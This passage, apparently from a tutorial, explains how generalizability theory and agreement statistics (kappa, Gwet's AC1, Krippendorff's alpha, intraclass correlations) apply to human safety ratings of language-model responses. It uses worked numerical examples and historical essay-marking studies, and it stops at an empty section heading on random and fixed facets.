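# How many human raters a safety evaluation needs: generalizability theory and inter-rater reliability

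## Why human safety ratings vary and what reliability means

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out how much of a score reflects the thing being tested, and how much reflects the raters, the questions and the day of scoring. Educational psychologists developed it for examinations and other tests of people. Developers of large language models now have a similar problem, because the people they pay to judge whether a model's responses are harmful or honest often disagree. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different people give similar scores to the same material. Anyone running a safety evaluation needs to know how many raters and test prompts it takes for a second run, with different raters, to give much the same result.

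### What raters do

A rater sees a prompt and a model's response, which together make up one item. The rater judges the item using a rubric, a written guide to what counts as harmful and what each score means. The judgement may be a yes/no label, a score from 1 to 5, or a preference between two responses to the same prompt.

OpenAI ran a task of this kind for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on training models to help as far as safety allows instead of simply refusing. Its researchers drew 2,000 prompts from real use, concentrating on illicit behaviour. Reviewers saw each prompt with two responses from different models, in random order and without the models' names. They scored each response for safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), said which was more helpful, and picked the one that better balanced help against harm. The researchers then counted scores of 2 and 3 as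 safe and 0 and 1 as unsafe. This erased one-point differences between reviewers except those between 1 and 2, which became disagreements about whether a response was safe. Reviewers relied on a definition of safety (the risk of enabling harm) and their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's content policy, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the scores more subjective.

Having three to five raters judge each comparison is ordinary practice, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Many teams then merge the ratings into a single label before releasing the data, and often don't keep a lasting ID for each rater. Nobody can then check whether one harsh rater gave most of the low scores.

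### One response, three scores

Suppose three people rate a response for safety on a 1 to 5 scale, where 5 is safest, and give it 2, 4 and 4. At least four things could explain the 2.

- The first rater is strict. She scores nearly everything a point or two below her colleagues, so her 2 is mostly information about her. Her habit is an example of rater leniency, a person's general tendency to score high or low (here, low).
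- She read this particular response differently. She is no stricter than the others in general, but she noticed that a cautious-sounding paragraph names the one ingredient a reader would need.
- She had a careless moment. It was her two-hundredth item of the day, and tomorrow she would give it a 4.
- She has a different view of harm. She thinks a clear explanation of how locks fail is dangerous because burglars can read, and her colleagues think public information is harmless. She would give the same 2 tomorrow, and people who share her view would give it too.

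The psychologist Cyril Burt described these sources of variation in 1936, writing for an inquiry into British examinations. He distinguished leanings an examiner shares with a school of thought, the examiner's own personal feelings, and chance factors such as fatigue or a lapse of attention. Pilkington (1967), in *The Problem of Subjectivity in Marking in English Composition*, quotes the passage and tries out one remedy. Eight lecturers at McGill University marked eighty essays alone and then in pairs that matched severe markers with lenient ones and timid markers with reckless ones. The pairs varied less than the individuals had. Pooling any two markers would produce some of that gain, but matching opposites is a sensible way to deal with differences in strictness. It helps much less with carelessness and does not resolve disputes over what good writing is.

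A researcher cannot tell from the three scores alone which explanation is right. She would need a rater's scores on many items that other people also rated to identify that rater as strict, and repeat ratings of the same item by the same person to detect carelessness.

The Spectator's *The Examiners Examined* (1936) describes how Sir Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes sent fifteen school history scripts, all of which had received the same middling mark, to fourteen experienced examiners. The new marks ranged from 21 to 70 out of 96. At least a year later, the same examiners marked the scripts again, and in 92 of 210 cases (44 per cent) they changed their own earlier verdict of fail, pass or credit. Middling scripts are probably close to a boundary between verdicts, so this figure likely overstates how often examiners would change their verdicts on an ordinary batch.

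### Variance, true score and error

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is: the average squared distance from their mean. The scores 2, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3.33 and lie 1.33, 0.67 and 0.67 away from it, so their variance is (1.78 + 0.44 + 0.44) / 3, or about 0.89. (To estimate the spread in a wider group of raters from these three, a statistician would divide by 2 and get 1.33.)

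The older way of thinking about such spread is classical test theory, which Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, traces to the early twentieth century and in particular to Charles Spearman's work of 1904 on how measurement error weakens correlations. Its basic model is

$$X = T + E$$

where $X$ is the score someone actually gave, $T$ is the true score and $E$ is error. "True" has a narrow meaning here. $T$ is the average an item would get if the same rating procedure could run again and again, with fresh raters of the same kind. It need not be the correct answer. Pilkington, for instance, had no outside standard for an essay's merit and used the mean of all eight lecturers as the "true" mark.

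If error is unrelated to the true score, the variances add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

If the true scores of a large batch of responses have a variance of 0.6, and a single rating has an error variance of 0.9, then one rating per response has a reliability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40. Averaging three ratings per response with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.3 and raises reliability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67.

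Because reliability is a ratio, it can be low even when raters agree well. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), models' scores for "safety calibration" had a reliability of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other dimension reached at least 0.80. The paper attributes this to nearly every model scoring close to the maximum, which left very few real differences to detect, rather than to disagreement among raters.

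### Why one error term is not enough

The single term $E$ combines errors from a rater's strictness, an odd reading and a moment of carelessness. When the score describes a whole model, $E$ also includes error from the evaluators' choice of prompts. Classical theory can estimate the total error, but an evaluator with money for more ratings needs to know how much comes from each source to decide whether to spend it on more raters or more items.

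*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module for the National Council on Measurement in Education, uses an invented writing test in which students write essays on set prompts and raters mark them. The error variance for one essay marked by one rater is 0.39. If a second rater marks the same essay, the error variance falls to 0.30. If the first rater instead marks a second essay by the same student on a different prompt, it falls to about 0.23. Someone who knew only the total of 0.39 would halve it and expect about 0.20 either way, which is too optimistic and gives no reason to prefer one option over the other.

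Prompts matter more in this example because Brennan chose figures in which students do well on one topic and badly on another, while raters mostly agree. With other figures, the advice would reverse. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab that applies these methods to AI systems, warns that adding items does nothing when rater disagreement is the problem. That is a little too strong, because adding items also adds raters if new people rate the new items. But if the same few people rate everything, their shared strictness stays in the average no matter how many items they rate.

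Generalizability theory replaces the single term with several. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of slides from the same council, writes the change as

$$X = T + E_1 + E_2 + \dots$$

with a separate error for each source. The variance belonging to each source is a variance component, and with estimates of those components in hand the evaluator can compare the two purchases before paying for either.

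### Why essay marking needed the theory

A multiple-choice test has an answer key, so it does not matter much who marks it, but an essay's mark depends on the student, the topic and the marker.

A paper's grade can depend heavily on who marks it. In an experiment at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 distinguished readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. Their report, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, found that 94 per cent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order of the papers. More than half the variability came from random error or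 individual taste. The rest came from a solid core of agreement on merit and from five "schools of thought" about what good writing is. The researchers deliberately set no common standards because they wanted to see how the readers' opinions differed. A trained panel with a rubric should agree more closely, but OpenAI's reviewers had no policy to apply and were in some ways more like the readers of 1961.

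Most researchers date generalizability theory to a 1972 monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that the four did most of the work in the 1960s and that one could trace the ideas back to the 1920s. Essay examiners still use the theory, now partly to check AI raters. With two writing tasks and two raters, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

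### Reliable ratings can still be wrong

A procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if that result measures what it should. A procedure whose results are mostly noise cannot be valid, but a very consistent one can still measure the wrong thing.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) shows that a rater's consistency can be almost unrelated to its accuracy. Language models scored people for depression from conversations, and their scores on the separate symptoms were highly consistent, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of such consistency, with a maximum of 1) of 0.91. Across models, however, the correlation between this consistency and accuracy in telling who was depressed was only 0.02, and it was −0.06 when the researchers repeated the analysis on new models. A model can form one overall impression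 of a person and apply it to every symptom, which makes its scores consistent whether or not the impression is right. Models whose scores held steady when the researchers reworded the instructions did tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71.

The same thing can happen with people. If no one on a panel knows any chemistry, the raters may agree perfectly that a workable synthesis route is harmless.

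### Three decisions that rest on the ratings

How reliable a rating must be depends on how it will be used. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* uses a common rule of thumb that reliability should be at least 0.80 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. These cut-offs are only a rough guide, because a set of very different models can produce a coefficient of 0.80 even when the error is too large to separate the best two.

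The first use is comparing models. In OpenAI's study, human reviewers judged 90 per cent of responses from GPT-5 Thinking safe, against 85 per cent for the older o3. The error that matters for this comparison is the error in the gap of five percentage points. Since the same reviewers saw both responses to a prompt, a reviewer who is harsh on everything lowers both figures, and much of the harshness cancels out in the gap. Pandita and colleagues ask how many ratings per item it takes to tell one model from another reliably.

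Certifying a single model requires more of the ratings than comparing two models, because there is no second score to cancel out the raters' harshness. Suppose a developer will release a model only if people judge at least 95 per cent of its responses safe. A strict panel could fail a model that a lenient panel would pass on the same responses, so the level of the scores has to be right as well as their order.

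Ratings also serve as training data. Developers commonly use people's preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which response a person would choose, and then use its predictions to adjust the language model. For this purpose, each response needs a usable label of its own. With the error variance of 0.9 from the earlier example, the mean of three ratings has a standard error of about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, enough to move a borderline response across a cut-off. Averaging over 2,000 responses would reduce this rating error to about 0.01 points if every error were independent, but the error would remain much larger if a few strict raters had each scored hundreds of responses.

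## Agreement statistics and what they leave out

Researchers who collect human labels commonly publish a coefficient of rater agreement, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement*. There are many such coefficients, and the same set of ratings can be judged "poor" or "almost perfect" depending on which one is used, according to ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. A researcher who wants to defend a rating procedure can therefore choose the coefficient that makes agreement look highest.

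### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two people label 1,000 model responses as safe or unsafe:

| | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: unsafe | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| First rater: safe | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Two raters who each flag 30 of 1,000 responses and agree on 960 have 96 per cent agreement. If they had each flagged 30 at random, they would have agreed on about 94 per cent, which is almost the lowest agreement possible. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the raters' flagging rates set a floor on agreement. Here the raters have only 60 flags between them, so they can disagree on at most 60 responses, and the floor is 94 per cent.

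Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It takes the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same flagging rate but labelled independently of the other. In the example, $p_e$ = 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.31.

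Now suppose harm is common. The raters agree that 480 responses are unsafe and 480 are safe, and each flags 20 that the other does not. They still agree on 96 per cent of responses, but $p_e$ is now only 0.50, so kappa is 0.46 / 0.50 = 0.92.

### Two readings of the low kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Many researchers have since treated the low kappa as a distortion caused by prevalence, the share of items in a category. The best argument for this view is that kappa can fall while the raters' skill stays the same. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) plots kappa for pairs of raters who correctly detect and correctly clear items at fixed rates, and finds that the effect begins to show once more than 60 per cent of items belong to one category.

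Suppose each of two raters catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the responses are unsafe, the raters agree on 89 per cent and kappa is 0.78. If only 1 per cent are unsafe, they agree on 96 per cent and kappa is 0.27. In that second case, they would both flag eight or nine responses in 1,000 and each flag about 20 alone. Those counts almost exactly match the table above, so competent raters could have produced it.

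The other reading is that kappa is low because the raters really disagree about most of the responses that matter. Of the 50 responses that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 10. When one rater flags a response, there is a one in three chance that the other does too. Even the competent raters described above would each flag about 29 responses, only nine of which were truly unsafe. Vach and Gerke lean towards this reading. They argue that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, and that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement rate.

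Both readings are correct. A kappa of 0.31 is poor evidence that the raters lack skill, and nobody should compare it with a kappa of 0.78 from a batch of hostile prompts where half the responses were harmful. But it is good evidence that a single rater's flag on this batch means little without a second opinion. That usually matters more in an evaluation looking for rare harms, because its results depend on the flags.

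The 950 shared "safe" labels deserve more credit if the raters actually checked each item for harm. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers who leave most boxes on a defect checklist unticked but have still inspected each part, so their agreement that nothing is wrong is meaningful. They contrast this with people who argue over whether an ambiguous drawing shows a rabbit or a duck but all agree that it shows no other animal. Adding more animals to the list raises their agreement without making them any better at the task. Twenty harm categories that never come up would inflate safety raters' agreement in the same way. It helps to report agreement separately for each label, which in the example is 33 per cent for "unsafe" (20 of the 60 flags match) and 98 per cent for "safe".

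Skewed labels of this kind are common in safety work. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which assembled a bank of requests for malicious code, analysed eight sets of prompts. In four of them, at least 99 per cent of prompts received the same consensus label. Average agreement on those four ranged from 0.85 to 0.989, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was slightly below zero. The paper attributes this to prevalence. That explanation is convincing for the set with 0.989 agreement, where almost all the labels were the same, but less so at 0.85. If there were just two labels, a kappa near zero at that level means that about 8 per cent of individual labels were dissents, scattered across prompts more or less at random.

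### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a ["paradox-resistant alternative"]() to kappa.

 It has the same form, but with a different chance term:

$$AC1 = \frac{p_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin on the others, so that chance agreement can arise only on the coin-flip items. He took a lopsided set of labels as a sign that there was little guessing. In the rare-harm example $\gamma$ is 0.058 and AC1 is 0.96. With half the responses unsafe, AC1 is 0.92. So it moves in the opposite direction to kappa, and is higher when harm is rare.

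*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, argues for AC1 using diagnoses of personality disorder. Four pairs of raters agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1 and their AC1 values from 0.757 to 1, which the paper describes as closer to the percentages.

AC1 can be high even when raters share no information. Vach and Gerke give an example in which two raters each say "positive" 90 per cent of the time and disagree as often as those rates permit, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. If each rater flagged 3 per cent of responses, AC1 would be 0.94 even if they never flagged the same response.

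If a lazy rater who clicks "safe" on everything replaced the second rater in the example, agreement would rise from 96 to 97 per cent and AC1 from 0.96 to 0.97, but kappa would fall from 0.31 to exactly 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one of its two annotators chose the dominant label every time, and it relies on AC1 and raw agreement instead. The zero reflects the fact that unvarying labels cannot show whether the annotator would have noticed an exception, though the annotator may well have been right every time.

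AC1 is therefore a poor choice as the main statistic for rare harms. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports raw agreement with two chance-corrected coefficients because its safety labels are skewed.

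### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

On a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5, but plain kappa counts them equally. Weighted kappa charges each disagreement according to its distance on the scale:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed average penalty}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

The penalty may be the distance itself (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

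Data in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, show how much kappa depends on the way disagreements are weighted. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed exactly on 64 patients (43 per cent), were one class apart on 64, two apart on 17 and three apart on 4. Unweighted kappa is 0.21, linear weighted kappa is 0.38 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.52.

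Weighting kappa does not remove the prevalence problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports one set of quality scores on which two raters agreed exactly in 78.6 per cent of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. This can happen when each rater gives a few cases a lower score but the two never mark down the same case.

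Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is more general. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. In the rare-harm example, the raters disagree on 0.04 of the responses. Two labels drawn at random from all 2,000 would differ with probability 0.0582, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0582 = 0.31, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than chance predicts, which has happened even among psychiatrists.

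According to Stanford AIMS Lab, alpha works with any number of raters, with categories or scales, and with missing ratings, which suits projects where each person labels only part of the data. But it is just as sensitive to prevalence. *RedactionBench* (2026) calculated alpha separately for text that must be redacted and text that is harmless. Within each type, nearly all the labels were the same, so $D_e$ shrank and alpha dropped despite high raw agreement. A safety team that calculates alpha separately for each harm category can expect the same problem.

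### Intraclass correlations

For numerical ratings, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items. It has several forms, and Shrout and Fleiss (1979) complained in *Intraclass Correlations* that researchers often failed to report which one they had used.

Here $\sigma^2_i$ is the variance between items, $\sigma^2_r$ is the variance from rater leniency, $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variance, which combines odd readings and careless moments, and $K$ is the number of ratings per item. The last two columns show Shrout and Fleiss's results from applying each form to one dataset, in which four judges scored the same six targets.

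| Form | One rater | Mean of K raters | Example, one judge | Example, mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | $\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_w}$ | $\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_w/K}$ | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | $\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e}$ | $\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + (\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e)/K}$ | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Two-way, consistency | $\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_e}$ | $\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_e/K}$ | 0.71 | 0.91 |

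The one-way form is for designs in which each item has its own set of raters. This makes it impossible to separate a rater's strictness from a response's quality, so differences in leniency and all other within-item variation go into one term, $\sigma^2_w$. Using this form when the same raters scored every item, as in the table, underestimates reliability.

The two-way forms require the raters to score the same items. Absolute agreement counts differences in leniency between raters as error, while consistency ignores them. In the example, the variance is about 2.6 between targets, 5.2 between judges and 1.0 residual. The judges put the targets in much the same order, but some scored far higher than others.

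The statistician John Bartko held that only absolute agreement should be called rater reliability. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, arguing that differences in the judges' average scores don't matter if the same judges rate everything and the researcher cares only about relative standing. In a safety evaluation, consistency is therefore appropriate for comparing two models scored by the same people, while absolute agreement is appropriate for certification, or for a project in which each rater scores a separate batch and the team pools the results.

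In many large projects, raters overlap on some items but not on others, so the data are neither one-way nor fully crossed. Ten Hove and colleagues warn against treating such data as either, and extend the formulas to cover them.

### Why a coefficient falls when items hardly differ

The variance formulas also explain the rare-harm result. If unsafe labels count as 1 and safe labels as 0, the raters' disagreement on 4 per cent of responses gives an error variance of 0.02 (half the average squared difference between their scores). This variance is the same whether harm is rare or common.

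The variance between responses depends on how often raters flag them, even when the variance from rater noise stays at 0.02. When each rater flags 3 per cent of responses, the total variance of a rater's labels is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0091 for real differences between responses, so the reliability is 0.0091 / 0.0291 = 0.31. When each rater flags half, the total is 0.25, which leaves 0.23, and the reliability is 0.23 / 0.25 = 0.92. Reliability is higher in the second case because the variance between responses is about 25 times as large.

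Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, found the same pattern on longer scales. They had two AI models score almost 8,000 messages from political discussions. On respect for social groups, the models agreed exactly on 92.6 per cent of messages, but the ICC was 0.29. On how well a message justified its position, they agreed exactly on 76.2 per cent, and the ICC was 0.81. Nearly all the messages got the same score for respect, while the quality of justification varied a good deal. They also compared one of the models with a consensus of human raters on 89 messages, and found 73 per cent exact agreement on respect for groups, with an ICC of 0.04.

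A low coefficient on a well-behaved model's responses therefore means that the ratings are nearly useless for ranking those responses by safety, but it is not a reason to replace the raters. The error variance is more informative than the coefficient for estimating how often the model misbehaves.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The most familiar labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They gave no derivation for these divisions, which they described as "clearly arbitrary" and offered as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis data. In those data the neurologists agreed exactly in 43 per cent of cases, and their kappa counts as "fair".

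Later writers dropped the restriction. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (2020) says that Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a guideline for practitioners, which goes further than the original sentence. Others apply the labels to AC1. Vach and Gerke object that this amounts to "whitewashing", because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. For the 1,000 responses above, switching from kappa to AC1 would change the raters' label from "fair" to "almost perfect".

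Cicchetti's scale is a little stricter at the bottom and more generous at the top. The test publisher Pearson (2017), which uses the scale for ICCs, lists it as poor below 0.40, fair from 0.40 to 0.59, good from 0.60 to 0.74 and excellent from 0.75. *Guidelines, criteria, and rules of thumb* (1994) presents the scale among "simple rules of thumb" for clinicians choosing a psychological test. That is at least a definite purpose, but it is very different from deciding whether to release a language model.

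Krippendorff's thresholds began as the working policy of a study of television violence in the late 1960s. He and his colleagues reported variables with a reliability above 0.80 and used those between 0.67 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. His 1980 textbook on content analysis suggested that the policy might guide other studies. Unlike the Landis and Koch labels, the thresholds tie each number to a use, but they still rest on one team's experience rather than on a calculation of the consequences of errors.

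None of these scales accounts for prevalence or the number of raters who contributed to a score. An evaluator who knows how the ratings will be used can work out directly how much error is tolerable.

### What one coefficient cannot tell

The full table partly shows why the neurologists disagreed, which their kappa of 0.21 does not. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the 149 patients certain cases and the New Orleans neurologist only 44, so much of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness.

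The remedy for disagreement depends on why raters disagree. In two hypothetical panels, each rater scores the same 1,000 responses from one model on a five-point scale. Members of the first panel differ mainly in strictness, while members of the second are about equally strict but interpret particular responses differently. The standard errors below cover only rating error.

| | Members differ in strictness | Members differ over particular responses |
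|---|---|---|
| Variance between responses | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Variance from leniency | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standard error of the model's average, two raters | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Standard error of the model's average, three raters | 0.52 | 0.18 |

An evaluator couldn't tell the two panels apart by their ICC, which is 0.40 for both. But the model's average score is almost three times as uncertain with the panel whose raters differ in strictness. Adding a third rater reduces the standard error by 0.11 points on that panel and by 0.04 on the other. Training the raters together on where to draw the line might help the panel that differs in strictness even more than a third rater would, but it would do little for the other panel.

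Also reporting the consistency ICC would distinguish these panels, since it is 0.86 for the panel whose raters differ in strictness and 0.43 for the other. Without repeat ratings, readers still could not tell whether the second panel's residual variance of 0.8 came from stable differences of opinion or from carelessness.

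## Splitting the variance of ratings into its sources

A generalizability study, or G study, uses ratings from a pilot or a finished evaluation to estimate how much of their variance comes from each source. An evaluator can use the estimates to tell whether raters differ mainly in strictness or over particular responses, and to predict how reliable a larger or smaller panel would be.

### Responses crossed with raters

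In the simplest design, every rater scores every response once. The score that rater $r$ gives to response $i$ is then a sum of four parts:

$$X_{ir} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_r + \nu_{ir,e}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all responses and raters. The response effect $\nu_i$ is the response's average score minus the grand mean. The rater effect $\nu_r$ is the rater's average score minus the grand mean, which measures her leniency. The last part is whatever remains of the score. Suppose the grand mean is 3.5 on a scale where 5 is safest, a response is 0.8 points less safe than average, and a rater scores 0.4 points below the average rater. The first three parts add up to 2.3, so if she gives the response a 2, the remainder is −0.3.

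The remainder combines odd readings, known as the interaction between response and rater, with careless slips, because one score per rater per response cannot separate them. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e$$

The traditional way to estimate these components starts from three mean squares. The mean square for responses is the variance of the responses' average scores, multiplied by the number of raters $n_r$. The mean square for raters is the variance of the raters' average scores, multiplied by the number of responses $n_i$. For the residual mean square, the analyst takes the remainder of every score, squares it, adds up the squares and divides by $(n_i - 1)(n_r - 1)$. NCME gives the values these should have on average:

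$$E[MS_i] = \sigma^2_e + n_r\sigma^2_i \qquad E[MS_r] = \sigma^2_e + n_i\sigma^2_r \qquad E[MS_e] = \sigma^2_e$$

The residual variance appears in all three because even an average of many scores contains some leftover noise. Putting the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones and solving gives the estimates:

$$\hat\sigma^2_i = \frac{MS_i - MS_e}{n_r} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_r = \frac{MS_r - MS_e}{n_i} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_e = MS_e$$

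Suppose five raters score the same 100 responses, and the mean squares are 2.65 for responses, 15.65 for raters and 0.65 for the residual. The response component is (2.65 − 0.65) / 5 = 0.40, the rater (leniency) component is (15.65 − 0.65) / 100 = 0.15, and the residual component is 0.65.

| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.40 | 33% | A response's average over all possible raters typically lies about 0.63 points from the grand mean |
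| Raters | 0.15 | 13% | A rater's personal average typically lies about 0.39 points from the grand mean |
| Remainder | 0.65 | 54% | A score typically lies about 0.81 points from what the response and the rater's leniency would predict |

Raters have by far the largest mean square but the smallest variance component, because each rater's average is based on 100 scores. Someone who compared the mean squares directly would attribute most of the disagreement to differences in leniency, and might spend the budget on training raters to be equally strict. Even if that training worked perfectly, it would remove only 0.15 of the 0.80 variance of single scores around a response's average, and two raters scoring the same response would still typically differ by more than a point.

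### Models, prompts and raters

Comparing models requires a larger design. If every model answers the same prompts and every rater scores every answer, the variance has seven components. NCME's slides give figures for an invented writing test, with students in place of models. The six components other than the student component add up to 0.39, which is the error variance in Brennan's example of one essay marked by one rater.

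| Component | Meaning in a safety evaluation | Writing test |
|---|---|---|
| Models, $\sigma^2_m$ | Some models are safer than others on average | 0.25 |
| Prompts, $\sigma^2_p$ | Some prompts draw worse answers from every model | 0.06 |
| Raters, $\sigma^2_r$ | Some raters are stricter with everything | 0.02 |
| Model by prompt, $\sigma^2_{mp}$ | A model does unusually badly on particular prompts | 0.15 |
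| Model by rater, $\sigma^2_{mr}$ | A rater is harsher on one model, perhaps because she dislikes its tone | 0.04 |
| Prompt by rater, $\sigma^2_{pr}$ | A rater is harsher on every answer to one prompt, say about drugs | 0.00 |
| Remainder, $\sigma^2_{mpr,e}$ | A rater reads one model's answer to one prompt differently, or slips | 0.12 |

Even if the raters in the writing test agreed perfectly, 0.21 of the 0.39 would remain, because it comes from the choice of prompt. An agreement coefficient calculated on the raters alone would not measure any of that 0.21.

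### How signal becomes error

The object of measurement determines which components count as error. For labelling training data, the object is the single response, and the whole 0.40 in the first example is signal. Now suppose the 100 responses came from five models answering the same 20 prompts, and that the 0.40 consists of 0.05 between models, 0.15 between prompts and 0.20 for models doing well on some prompts and badly on others. An evaluator who wants to describe the models has a signal of only 0.05, and the other 0.35 joins the error. As a measure of the response, a single rating is 33 per cent signal. As a measure of the model, it is 4 per cent signal, though nobody has changed a score. (If the aim is only to rank models that all answered the same prompts, the 0.15 drops out, because a hard prompt lowers every model's score.)

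If all 100 responses came from a single model, the variance of 0.40 between responses would add error to the estimate of that model's average, but averaging over 100 responses would reduce it to 0.004. The remainder of 0.65 would fall to 0.0013 over 500 ratings. The leniency variance of 0.15 would fall only to 0.03, because there are just five raters. Leniency is the smallest component in the table, but it would account for about 85 per cent of the error in the model's average.

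### Adding occasions

Ratings also depend on when raters make them. Hartog and Rhodes's examiners changed 44 per cent of their own verdicts on a second marking, and a G study can measure such changes if the same raters score the same responses on two or more days. Responses, raters and occasions again produce seven variance components. The occasion component captures days when everyone is stricter, perhaps after a news story about AI. The rater-by-occasion component captures changes in how strict one rater is compared with the others, as when someone is harsh on Monday and mild on Thursday.

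Repeating the ratings on a second day also splits the remainder of the simpler design into a stable part and a passing part. A rater's unusual reading of a response will reappear on the second day if it reflects a stable opinion and will usually vanish if it was a slip. Suppose that, after general changes between days are removed, the squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same response averages 0.50. Half of that, 0.25, is the variance of the passing part, which leaves 0.40 of the original 0.65 for stable differences in reading. Shorter work shifts might reduce the 0.25 but not the 0.40. If raters remember their first scores, the passing part will look smaller than it is.

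Stanford AIMS Lab points out that repetition also matters on the model's side, because the same language model can give a different answer each time it runs. Asking people to rate one saved answer twice doesn't measure this variation. The evaluator has to generate new answers to the same prompt and treat the run as a separate facet.

Each new facet roughly doubles the number of variance components, since $n$ crossed sources produce $2^n - 1$ components. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* needed 31 components for five sources, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, needed 15 for four.

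Most rating projects collect ratings on only one occasion. Brennan called this "the problem of one", and NCME warns that when a facet has only one condition, its variance component cannot be estimated and the reliability estimate is biased. If something about that day made certain responses look worse to every rater, the analysis counts the effect as a real difference between responses. Reliability estimated from a single session is therefore almost always at least as high as reliability across sessions.

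### Random and fixed facets

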